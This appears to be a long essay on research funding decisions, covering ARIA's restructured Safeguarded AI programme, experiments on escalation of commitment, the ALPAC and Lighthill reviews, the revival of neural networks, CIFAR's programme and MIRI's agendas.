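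ARIA came much closer to a kill criterion in April 2025, when it asked applicants to forecast general AI progress. It could have used the answers to set one. Suppose a team expects to raise the score on some measure from 20% to 80% by the end of 2027, and expects general-purpose models to reach 40% without its help. The team would add 40 points for £18 million, or £450,000 a point. If better models raise the 40% forecast to 70%, the team would add only 10 points, at £1.8 million each. ARIA could have promised to stop funding the team if the expected gain fell below, say, 20 points, and could have tested the newest models at every quarterly review.

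A written threshold would also protect teams from a funder that gets carried away by a few impressive models. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to supply many of the missing abilities, and he did not say which ones they would not. ARIA had set four objectives:

- build models of real-world systems that people can audit
- reason reliably from those models
- check whether a plan is safe
- train controllers that have a dependable backup.

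His forecast has held up well for the part of the third objective that depends on finding proofs. AI companies were already working on that, and Ammann's reading list includes a 2025 paper in *Nature* about AI that solves olympiad problems using formal proofs. ARIA has offered less evidence about the first and last objectives, which need data and engineering from particular industries. Ammann's plan keeps some of this work, for instance by asking the tools teams to support learned proofs of safety for neural controllers.

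General AI progress also could not supply the British non-profit that ARIA had wanted to create. AI companies would provide the abilities, but not an organisation to govern their use. ARIA's implicit answer is that there is little point in guarding abilities that others will release. This is reasonable for abilities that are already widespread, but weaker for any more advanced ones that the £18 million might have produced.

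The cancellation also left practical gaps. Under the 2025 timetable, the winning organisation would have approved the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and taken over their maintenance in 2027. Ammann's plan lists long-term maintenance as an unsolved problem. Before cancelling one part of a programme, a funder should check which other parts depend on it.

### Why ARIA kept the tools

ARIA argues that the tools become more valuable as AI improves, because people will need better ways to check software and proofs if AI agents write more of them. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the tools in training, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than ordinary tests. A proof has to cover every input, including those the tests would miss.

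General AI progress made the machine learning team less valuable and the tools more valuable. Other funders can ask whether each part of an alignment agenda would be worth more or less if next year's models were much better. A clear definition of what makes a system safe would probably gain value, since a stronger model could do more with it. A team that mainly works out routine proofs by hand would probably become less valuable.

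Even with this distinction, it is unclear whether these particular tools deserve the extra money. AI agents that write software quickly could also build the tools, perhaps much more cheaply in a year or two. ARIA's design also depends on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, providing a common language for very different kinds of model. It might fail to do so even if demand for verified software grows.

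ARIA could test its toolkit as it wanted to test the machine learning teams, by comparing it with what is already available. It could have the same AI agents verify the same set of programs, once with the toolkit and once with existing proof software. The 2025 timetable had the main software ready by September 2027, which leaves about three months for a comparison before the programme ends. If the toolkit showed no advantage, ARIA would have a good reason not to pay for its maintenance.

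### A successor from inside the team

Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, and ARIA writes that she had "effectively been running" it with Dalrymple. She also took part in the conversation that led to the first cancellation. She was therefore not the kind of newcomer that DARPA's short terms for managers are meant to bring in.

Still, Dalrymple himself gave up a phase he had designed, before he had a successor. He needed a question from a less involved senior colleague to prompt him. There was also no evidence in ARPA-E's figures that a new director makes an early end more likely, so changing directors may matter less than regular contact with someone who is free to suggest stopping.

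Ammann's plan drops the most ambitious part of Dalrymple's, the hope for an early international consensus, but it keeps and expands the tools, and ARIA left the existing contracts for them unchanged. An outsider might have examined the tools more sceptically, but would have needed months to understand them, in a programme with less than two years left. ARIA could get most of the benefits of both an insider and an outsider by keeping Ammann in charge and asking an outside group to review the tools.

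### Whether the safety goal survived

The programme's core mission is only partly the same, although ARIA maintains that it hasn't changed. The 2024 plan's two safety goals were to keep powerful AI agents within proven limits and to make society better able to withstand rogue AI. The second has survived and become the centre of the programme. Verified software is useful for this goal because a correct proof holds even if an untrusted AI wrote the software.

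The programme has mostly dropped its first goal. A proof that a firewall blocks certain attacks doesn't show what the AI that wrote the firewall might do elsewhere. Dalrymple wanted an alternative to trusting frontier models, but Ammann's plan relies partly on other people to keep those models trustworthy. One of the plan's open questions is whether ARIA should assume that the models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The plan still includes AI control of physical systems as a later application, but the programme may end before it reaches that stage.

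ARIA was right to change a plan whose assumptions had failed, but calling the change a "pivot" and a "sharper focus" makes it easy to miss that it dropped a goal. Another funder interested in gatekeepers needs to know that ARIA has largely stopped paying for them, and that it did so without finding out whether they work.

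## Experiments on why sponsors keep funding failing projects

Dalrymple expected ARIA's £18 million competition to have no winner, but planned to complete it until a colleague suggested stopping. Psychologists have studied this reluctance to stop since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they put people in charge of an investment, give them bad news about it and ask whether they want to continue.

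### Staw's two divisions

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to give $10 million in research money to one of a struggling company's two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Staw then told them that five years had passed. Some students learned that the division they had chosen was still losing money while the other had recovered, and the rest learned the opposite. They could then split another $20 million between the divisions however they liked.

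Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it 64.8% of the new money on average, or about $13 million, compared with 46% among those whose chosen division had done well. Students who had not made the first decision themselves favoured a failing division less strongly.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) objected that Staw's task had no wrong answer. The students did not know what another dollar would earn in either division, and a failing division might need the money more. Staw had shown that responsibility changes how people respond to failure, but not that it makes their decisions worse.

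Armstrong and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect, using advertising and product design instead of research. In seven comparisons with 365 business students, people gave 54.1% of the new money to a choice that had done badly and 55.2% to one that had done well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's own scenario with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever division looked more promising. But the study left out a step in which Staw's students had briefly justified their first choice. Writing down reasons may help commit people to a decision, and grant officers do it for every grant. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), followed a preregistered plan and reports partial support for Staw.

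With a record this mixed, nobody should assume that a funder who renews a weak grant is escalating.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of money already spent. In one experiment, a university theatre sold season tickets at randomly assigned prices of $15, $13 or $8. Everyone could see the same plays, so the price should not have affected attendance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly.

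This experiment used real money, but its evidence is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the early difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one. The wider literature provides stronger evidence. Across 98 measured effects, past spending clearly influences people, though its influence on whether they use something they have bought fades with time.

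Arkes and Blumer also asked students about a plane that radar could not detect. In every version of the story, a rival was already selling such a plane, and it was faster and more economical.

| Situation | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Your own $10 million project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You have spent nothing, and the plane would cost $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You have spent nothing, and the plane would cost $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
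| Another company's $10 million project is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company has spent nothing, and the plane would cost $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The last two rows help separate sunk cost from personal responsibility. Most students wanted to finish the plane even when it belonged to someone else, and imagining themselves in charge raised the share by about 20 percentage points. But in a scenario about ski trips, whether people had paid with their own money made no clear difference. Arkes and Blumer therefore drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement. They thought people continued mainly because stopping would make the earlier spending look like a waste.

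The plane comparison is flawed because only the version with the project 90% complete offered the result of $10 million of development for another $1 million. The rival's better plane may have made finishing pointless even at that price, but some of the gap probably reflects how little remained to be paid.

Students who had studied sunk costs were about as likely to be swayed by them as students who hadn't. In the ski scenario, students imagined holding tickets for two trips on the same weekend and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that term, 20 chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

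### Managers who had the figures

Later researchers gave people enough information for the decision to have a right answer. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to withdraw a new product that had failed. Between 45% and 100% of them kept it, depending on the version of the experiment. When the researchers gave the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

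In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) studied why people keep funding failing projects. Business students and middle managers read about a company that might invest $2.5 million in an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum. Even so, 68 of 130 participants (52%) chose to continue the project.

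In an experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some participants had made the launch decision themselves and knew that success would help their careers. Others had only given their boss anonymous forecasts, then spent the two years on another project. The researchers measured everyone's beliefs before and after the bad news. People who had started out more optimistic rated the same market results more favourably. Participants also gave more weight than before to the factors on which they thought the news was good. The researchers concluded that early optimism, rather than responsibility for the launch, led people to keep funding the project.

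Their figures support the weaker conclusion that people can escalate without being responsible for the launch decision, but that responsibility may matter as well. The odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high for people who had made that decision. After the researchers allowed for beliefs, the ratio was still about 2.2, but the estimate was no longer precise enough to be statistically significant. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, similarly concluded that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but neither is necessary.

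### Reputation, regret and loyalty

Sponsors may also continue because of what other people will think. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three experiments with 3,888 people that observers trust decision-makers who stay with a failing course of action, and that such decision-makers do tend to be more trustworthy. A sponsor who stops may therefore lose some trust even when stopping is right.

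Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, meta-analysed the many causes that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years for why people keep funding failing projects. One cause that has since received attention is the regret people expect to feel. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, ran two experiments with 302 innovation managers. Some managers thought about a promising project they had dropped too soon, and others about a failing one they had kept too long. The first group expected more regret about dropping the next project, which made those who focus on gains more likely to persist with it. A funder who often hears about good ideas that died for lack of support may react the same way.

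Evidence about loyalty is harder to find because most participants in these experiments never meet the people whose work they are judging. Nickel and colleagues describe an experiment in which entrepreneurs persisted more with losing projects when their team recommended it. Isin Guler's field study of venture capitalists is closer to grant-making, because venture capitalists fund companies in rounds and know the founders. They too kept financing weak companies, which Guler attributed partly to politics within their firms and to relations with other investors. Those pressures are related to loyalty, but they differ from a reluctance to put a friend out of work.

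### Which remedy answers which cause

Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

| Why the sponsor continues | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Stopping would make past spending look wasted | Leave past spending out of the renewal papers and show only the remaining cost |
| The sponsor chose the project | Have a different person decide on renewal |
| Early optimism colours the new evidence | Apply criteria that someone else wrote in advance |
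| Stopping would look like an admission of error | Give the sponsor a fixed term, so that a successor decides as a matter of routine |
| The sponsor is loyal to the team | Ask outside reviewers who do not know the team |

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to help executives stop failing projects. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking executives to write their own stopping rule at the launch, which some then ignored. A rule set for them in advance worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still. But none of the five brought escalation down to the level of the control group, in which 27 of 41 executives stopped.

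So it matters who writes a kill criterion. Open Philanthropy used the weaker method when it wrote its own loose conditions for renewing MIRI's grant. A funder could instead ask a sceptic of the agenda to draft the criterion, and let the team challenge it before the grant begins. The sceptic may misjudge what progress would look like, so the funder should still be able to override the criterion if it publishes its reasons.

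Evidence from outside the laboratory gives less support for bringing in new decision-makers. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, worked with a real organisation and found only conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, changing the decision-maker in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not end it. At ARPA-E, projects that changed director were no more likely to end early than other projects.

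Early optimism may partly explain why sponsors keep funding failing projects. A new programme officer who starts by reading the original case for the grant may pick up its author's optimism. The officer could instead read the latest results first and write down a provisional judgement before opening the old file.

*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) describes a case where it is better to keep the same person. Participants were shown the first investment as a real option, a payment that buys the right to continue later but no duty to, and their attention was drawn to particular events that would affect the later decision. When one of those events went badly, people who had made the first assessment took it more seriously and escalated less. A funder could describe a first grant for work on a named conjecture this way, and say beforehand that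 a refutation would make renewal unlikely. A grant based on a general hope that a theory will mature gives the funder no such event to watch for.

The evidence for the last two remedies in the table, fixed terms and outside review, is weaker. Both have plausible advantages, but none of these experiments tested them directly. Any threat to stop funding may also lead researchers to choose safer work, as people did in the lemonade experiment.

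### When persistence is reasonable

Economists have defended some of the behaviour that psychologists call a bias. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that continuing a project can be rational when past spending carries information, or when a reputation for persistence is valuable.

The first point can matter a lot. In the worked example at the start, a viable agenda had the same chance of success every year, so each year without a result made it less likely that the agenda was viable. If a viable agenda instead always takes exactly five years, and the other numbers stay the same, the funder initially expects to gain 20 units for a total cost of 10. After four years without a result, the chance of success is still 10%, because no result was due yet, but only 2 units of cost remain. The expected gain per unit of remaining cost is now five times what it was at the start.

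Money already spent is a reason to continue only if it has reduced the remaining work. A funder can check this by asking the team every year how much longer it needs. If the estimate has fallen from five years at the start to one year now, that reason may hold. If the answer is always "two more years", the money has not brought the result any closer.

Reputation can also justify continuing to fund a stalled project. If a funder drops teams at the first setback, good researchers may refuse to start slow projects. This matters more when one funder dominates a field, because nearly everyone in it watches how that funder treats its grantees. But a funder known for never giving up also attracts people whose work would fail a review. It can avoid this by paying for every year it promised, giving notice before it stops, and promising nothing beyond that.

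People also quit too early. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse effect when they made real choices. Most escalation experiments could not detect premature quitting because the researchers had designed the project to fail, so in the valve case, anything that made people stop more often counted as an improvement.

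A harsher reviewer can do more harm than good when some projects deserve to continue. Take 100 agendas with the costs and success rate of the original example, of which ten are viable and 90 are hopeless. Suppose a new reviewer stops an extra 20% of each group. Stopping 18 more hopeless agendas saves 36 units, but stopping two more viable ones loses 76, since a year of work on each costs 2 units and returns 40 on average. The new reviewer has to be better at telling viable agendas from hopeless ones, and the experiments with failing products provide no evidence that new reviewers are.

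### How far this applies to alignment funders

The executives in these studies had a market share, a financial forecast and a guaranteed price for getting out, while a funder of alignment theory has none of these. That lack of clear evidence probably leaves more room for early optimism. Nickel and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who had succeeded before were slower to leave a failing venture, especially when the feedback was ambiguous. A theory team with one admired result and several quiet years would put its funder in a similar position.

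Sponsors can also reasonably rely more on their earlier judgement when the new evidence is weak, which makes renewals such as MIRI's later grants even harder to interpret.

Alignment funders also get little practice at recognising failure. In another experiment that Nickel and colleagues describe, people who regretted escalating their commitment once did so less the next time. A funder whose agendas rarely fail outright may never learn this lesson, while a product manager may learn it within a year or two.

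Personal ties probably make stopping harder for alignment funders than it was for participants in these experiments. Funders often share a social circle with their grantees and may have to face the people whose salaries they ended, which no participant had to do. But funders who know a team well may also have seen progress that outsiders missed, so excluding everyone with a personal connection could exclude the best-informed judges. One compromise is to let those people give evidence while someone else decides.

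A funder could measure its own attachment with a version of the plane experiment. At each renewal, it would pay two outside reviewers to assess the same plan. One would see the grant's full history, and the other would see only the current results, the proposed work and the remaining cost, as though a new team had applied. If the first reviewer was consistently more generous over 20 or 30 renewals, the funder would know that history was influencing its decisions. It would then have to judge how much of that influence was justified, because a team's record is partly real evidence. The test might not work for the smallest agendas, because any reviewer qualified to judge the plan would probably recognise the team.

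## The ALPAC and Lighthill reviews and the approaches that later returned

Outside reviewers have no earlier grant to defend, so they should find it easier to recommend stopping. In 1966 the American committee ALPAC criticised research on machine translation, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill criticised much of artificial intelligence. Funders cut their support after both reviews. Computers now translate well and AI is a major industry, but the methods that succeeded were mostly not the ones the reviewers had criticised, so these successes do not by themselves show that the reviews were mistaken.

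### ALPAC's comparison of people and machines

By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had paid for machine translation for about ten years, mainly to read Russian science. That year, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and its other members were linguists, computer scientists and a psychologist. According to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, two of the members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. The committee presented its conclusions as unanimous, but Hirst (2013) reports in *Computational Linguistics* that Hays later claimed to have dissented.

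ALPAC decided that most of the research had a practical aim, so it asked whether the government needed machine translation. Its *Language and Machines* (1966) reports no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

The psychologist John Carroll measured translation quality by comparing three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. He asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate 144 sentences each for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. A second group, who could read Russian, also ranked the human translations above the machine ones.

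ALPAC then estimated what it would cost an imaginary agency to translate 11 million Russian words a year.

| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by an editor | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators helped by computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Part-time specialists working from home | Fair | $240,000 |
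| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |

Uncorrected output was cheap to make but slow to read. ALPAC put the cost of 1,000 Russian words at $21.60 for the part-time specialists and $7.63 for the machine. Machine output took each reader an extra 0.08 hours, and a reader's time cost $10 an hour. For N readers, the saving from using the machine was therefore:

saving = 21.60 − 7.63 − (10 × 0.08 × N) = 13.97 − 0.80N

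Machine translation saved money when a translation had up to 17 readers. One agency sent out 175 copies of most translations, which by this formula meant a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that everyone who received a copy read it. If only one recipient in ten did, there were 17.5 readers and the two methods cost almost the same. ALPAC suspected that the government was paying for translations nobody read, and recommended a study. It also cited another experiment in which people read machine output only 21% more slowly, though they understood much less of it. So the case against uncorrected output was weaker than the formula suggests. ALPAC had better grounds for objecting to corrected output, because editing made it more expensive than using part-time specialists, who also produced better translations.

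Some users disagreed. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) reports that scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom chose machine translation when they had a choice. It still calls the later funding cut "timely", because existing programmes had already done most of what they could.

### What ALPAC recommended and what funders did

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. It wanted the government to fund practical aids for human translators and to support computational linguistics as a science, including work on grammar, meaning and statistics.

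Before publication, another Academy committee worried that funders who read the report in isolation would cut funding for the linguistics research as well. Pierce therefore wrote a statement, which the Academy printed at the front of the report. He proposed four or five research centres costing $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5–3 million a year. He wanted large centres because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

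Funders acted on ALPAC's criticism but largely dropped its positive recommendations. Some language research found other sponsors, such as NASA, which paid for a system to answer geologists' questions about moon rocks. People gradually forgot ALPAC's positive recommendations. The blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) quotes a writer who had forgotten, "if I ever knew", that they existed.

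ALPAC put past spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for translation research in the United States, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment and work abroad. He says substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years after the report. Lehmann, who had led the machine translation project at the University of Texas, says in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the NSF paid no further attention to the subject until 1985.

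The committee did not cause all of this. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before it reported, and Georgetown's had received no money since 1963. Wayne State's project continued until 1972 and Texas's until 1975.

The damage to the field's reputation went further than the loss of money. In 1968 the researchers' association dropped "Machine Translation" from its name. Slocum recalls in *Later Years* that when he was hired to run the Texas project in 1979, he was well trained in language processing but knew virtually nothing about machine translation. Funders could have stopped paying for translation systems but kept funding a few people who could teach the subject.

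### How translation came back

The projects of the 1960s relied on dictionaries and on rules written by people. In 1987 Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began to translate with statistics instead, using methods it had developed for speech recognition. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is how likely someone is to write e in English, which the program estimated from English text. The second is how likely f is as a translation of e, which it estimated from existing translations.

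The program learned which words matched without anyone labeling the matches. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". At first it treats all three French words as equally likely translations of "the", so "la" has a probability of one third. But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, while "maison" and "fleur" each appear once, so the probability of "la" rises to 50% after one pass through the data and 60% after a second. As "la" becomes a more likely translation of "the", "maison" becomes the best match for "house".

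IBM used 40,000 sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, about 800,000 words in each language. Hirst says the results were at least as good as those of contemporary systems built on grammar and meaning. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, was less impressed and noted that the IBM system had not equalled SYSTRAN, a rule-based system. SYSTRAN had grown out of the Georgetown work that ALPAC criticised, so one of the old approaches had also survived and was still ahead 28 years after ALPAC's report.

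The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested the statistical idea in 1949, before ALPAC. Experts had dismissed it so thoroughly that in 1988 an anonymous conference reviewer rejected IBM's work, writing "The crude force of computers is not science" (quoted in the blog post *crude force of computers is not science*, 2010). *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) cites a later analysis of the field's papers that dates the field's turn to statistics to the same year.

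Longer support for the projects ALPAC reviewed probably would not have led to statistical machine translation. The approach needed far more machine-readable text than was available in 1964, when a large collection had one million words, all in English. Publishers began to produce such text in quantity only when they adopted computer typesetting. The methods came from speech recognition, which IBM was pursuing alongside the DARPA speech programme, so, as with Prout's hypothesis, the help came from people working on a different problem.

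ALPAC was therefore right about the systems it tested and reasonable about the near future. Its worst omission was avoidable. It considered only the American government's need for English translations of Russian. By 1977 Canada was using a computer to translate weather forecasts into French every day. If the committee had asked who else needed translation, it might have found a narrow task worth funding.

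### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

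Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that do a specific job, such as reading print or working out chemical structures.
- **B, building robots:** machines that imitate human abilities such as hand–eye coordination, conversation or solving puzzles, and are meant to link the other two categories.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that help explain how brains and minds work.

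Lighthill thought that research on automation and on computer models of the nervous system had made respectable though disappointing progress, and that the first should move closer to engineering and the second to biology. He thought that research on building robots, which was meant to connect the two, had failed to do so, which left no good reason to treat AI as one field.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at every step, it must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further. Programmers could avoid most of the search by adding rules of thumb, but Lighthill argued that the intelligence then came from the programmer. The programs worked only in the narrow area for which someone had supplied the knowledge.

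His judgements have a mixed record.

| Lighthill's view in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Learning systems that can handle large amounts of general knowledge will not arrive in the 20th century | They did not |
| AI will split into specialised fields within 25 years | Partly right: the study of language by computer separated from AI in the early 1990s |
| Chess programs owe their modest success to human knowledge, and learning does not help them | A program with hand-designed rules beat the world champion in 1997, but one that taught itself surpassed such programs in 2017 |
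| Recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the late 1990s |

Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion is real and that faster search alone would not produce general intelligence. The gap in his argument was his assumption that a person had to supply the missing knowledge. A program might also learn it from data, but Lighthill thought the same explosion limited learning to very small problems, such as recognising ten spoken digits.

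### The replies and the effect in Britain

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, because its purpose was to find general principles of intelligence and it had already given the other categories their programming languages and many of their ideas. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that finding ways around it was one of their goals. But he also wrote that little British work was first class and that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He did not think it would be profitable to spend, say, £1 million at once.

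The other replies were divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, thought AI's main value was to psychology. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but had not asked for their views. McCarthy, one of those Americans, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill cited no specific papers.

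If Lighthill had cited a source for each claim, others could have checked whether he had judged typical work or only the weakest. The council did well to print the replies, but it had commissioned one general survey from one person, and the debate that followed used his three categories.

According to an introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost ten years. Research continued on a smaller scale until the government's Alvey Programme brought new money in the 1980s. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations and expected the council's specialist committees to work out the details. One of the council's panels had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so the council had advice on both sides. The loss of confidence also went further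 than the survey itself, which had praised parts of A and C.

Neither side foresaw what would work. Lighthill put neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, in category C and valued them as theories of the brain. Sutherland, defending AI, cited as progress that researchers had stopped trying to recognise patterns by dividing up a space of many dimensions. Modern neural networks do roughly this, but they learn the dimensions from data. They also owe part of their design to studies of the visual cortex, so they provided the link between biology and automation that Lighthill had found missing.

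### Why neural networks lost support

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after each mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what such a network cannot do.

The best-known example is a network that should output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Its weights are a and b, and its threshold is t. Either input alone must produce a yes, so a and b are both greater than t. The output must be no when both inputs are off, so t is at least zero. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

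A second layer solves this problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit combines their results. In 1969 nobody had a good general method for training several layers, and Minsky and Papert made the "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron this way would be sterile. Many people failed to separate this mistaken guess from their correct proofs.

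In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error. Interest recovered, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories built networks that read cheques. In the 1990s other methods did as well on the small data sets of the time and were easier to analyse, so neural networks fell out of favour again. Hirst wrote in 2013 that they "did not prosper" in computational linguistics, three years before Google moved its translation service to them.

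A funder who turned down neural networks in 1970 was not clearly wrong. Training the network that made the approach famous in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At ten million operations a second, which was very fast for 1970, the training would have taken about 1,600 years. More money for perceptrons could not have made computers fast enough, although a little more might have led to backpropagation sooner.

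### CIFAR's small programme

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto, led the programme, whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and brought together perhaps two dozen people from computer science, neuroscience and psychology. The money went largely on regular meetings and some research support.

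In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues showed how to train deep networks one layer at a time, which drew new students to the subject. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered an image-labeling contest. Their network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks, which underlie today's language models.

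It is uncertain how much of this to credit to CIFAR. The 2012 network did not use the layer-by-layer training of 2006, and it depended on a huge set of labelled photographs and on graphics chips that other people had developed for other reasons. A Swiss group outside the programme was already winning image contests with similar networks in 2011. The revival would probably have happened without CIFAR, but later and with fewer trained people. The programme cost a few million dollars in total, so bringing the revival forward by even one year would have been well worth the money.

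CIFAR's programme was cheap because universities already paid its members' salaries and other grants paid for much of their research. A few meetings a year would not keep an alignment team together if its members' salaries come from the grant. A funder who wants to copy CIFAR could help those members find university posts first.

Neural networks had also produced more results by 2004 than most stalled alignment theories have now. Banks used them to read cheques, and anyone could compare their scores on handwritten digits with those of other methods. CIFAR was backing an unfashionable method that already worked on small problems. The method's later success is weaker evidence for funding an agenda that has not yet produced anything outsiders can test.

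### The agendas nobody remembers

People tell the story of neural networks because the approach came back. Suppose funders drop 100 lines of research, and five later succeed. If historians write about all five and only five of the other 95, half of the decisions people read about will look like mistakes, although only 5% of the dropped lines succeeded.

Many ideas in language research did not return. In the 1970s several groups built programs that interpreted short stories using hand-written knowledge about everyday events. The programs had tiny vocabularies, and their builders tended to assume that the programs needed only more knowledge and more time. Few people would cite this work as a reason to be patient with stalled research. Eugene Charniak, one of its pioneers, turned to statistics in the early 1990s. When he accepted a lifetime achievement award in 2011, he said that his research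 before 1992 was not worth looking at.

People who cite revivals also tend to confuse a goal with a method. Machine translation came back, but mostly without the rules that researchers were writing in the 1960s. A team working on a particular theory of agents can't cite machine translation as support for its agenda just because someone may eventually solve alignment.

Revivals are also an unreliable count of wrongful stops, because most wrongful stops go unnoticed. A fairer estimate would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as ALPAC's appendix on funding, which the National Academies have put online. It records individual NSF grants worth $6,585,227 in total, and a historian could trace what became of each project. Hutchins gives a first impression by naming six university projects that ended before or after the report. He mentions that two later continued in some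 form: Georgetown's, through SYSTRAN, and the one in Texas, which Siemens revived in 1978. Six cases are far too few to set a rate, and a project's survival doesn't show that it deserved the money. But a funder would learn more about the risk of stopping too early from tracing a full list than from stories about neural networks.

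## Ending an agenda and keeping its ideas: MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Neural networks could return partly because researchers had published their early results and a few people never stopped working on the approach. An agenda that leaves neither papers nor people is much harder to revive. MIRI ended a mostly secret agenda in 2020 and a largely published one in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, though its research had not failed, and one of its members wrote a long final report.

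### The agenda MIRI kept secret

MIRI continued the Agent Foundations work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed, but in 2017 its leaders started another agenda that excited them more. *2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) describes it only in outline. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which produces systems that people struggle to understand. The alternative would be just as general, but transparent from the start. MIRI also ran software experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than any that researchers had tried out in software before. Engineers could help with this work, whereas Agent Foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

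Soares called the purpose of both agendas "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 could not reason coherently about infinity, but a student can today because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. Soares hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization". He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research "to die soon".

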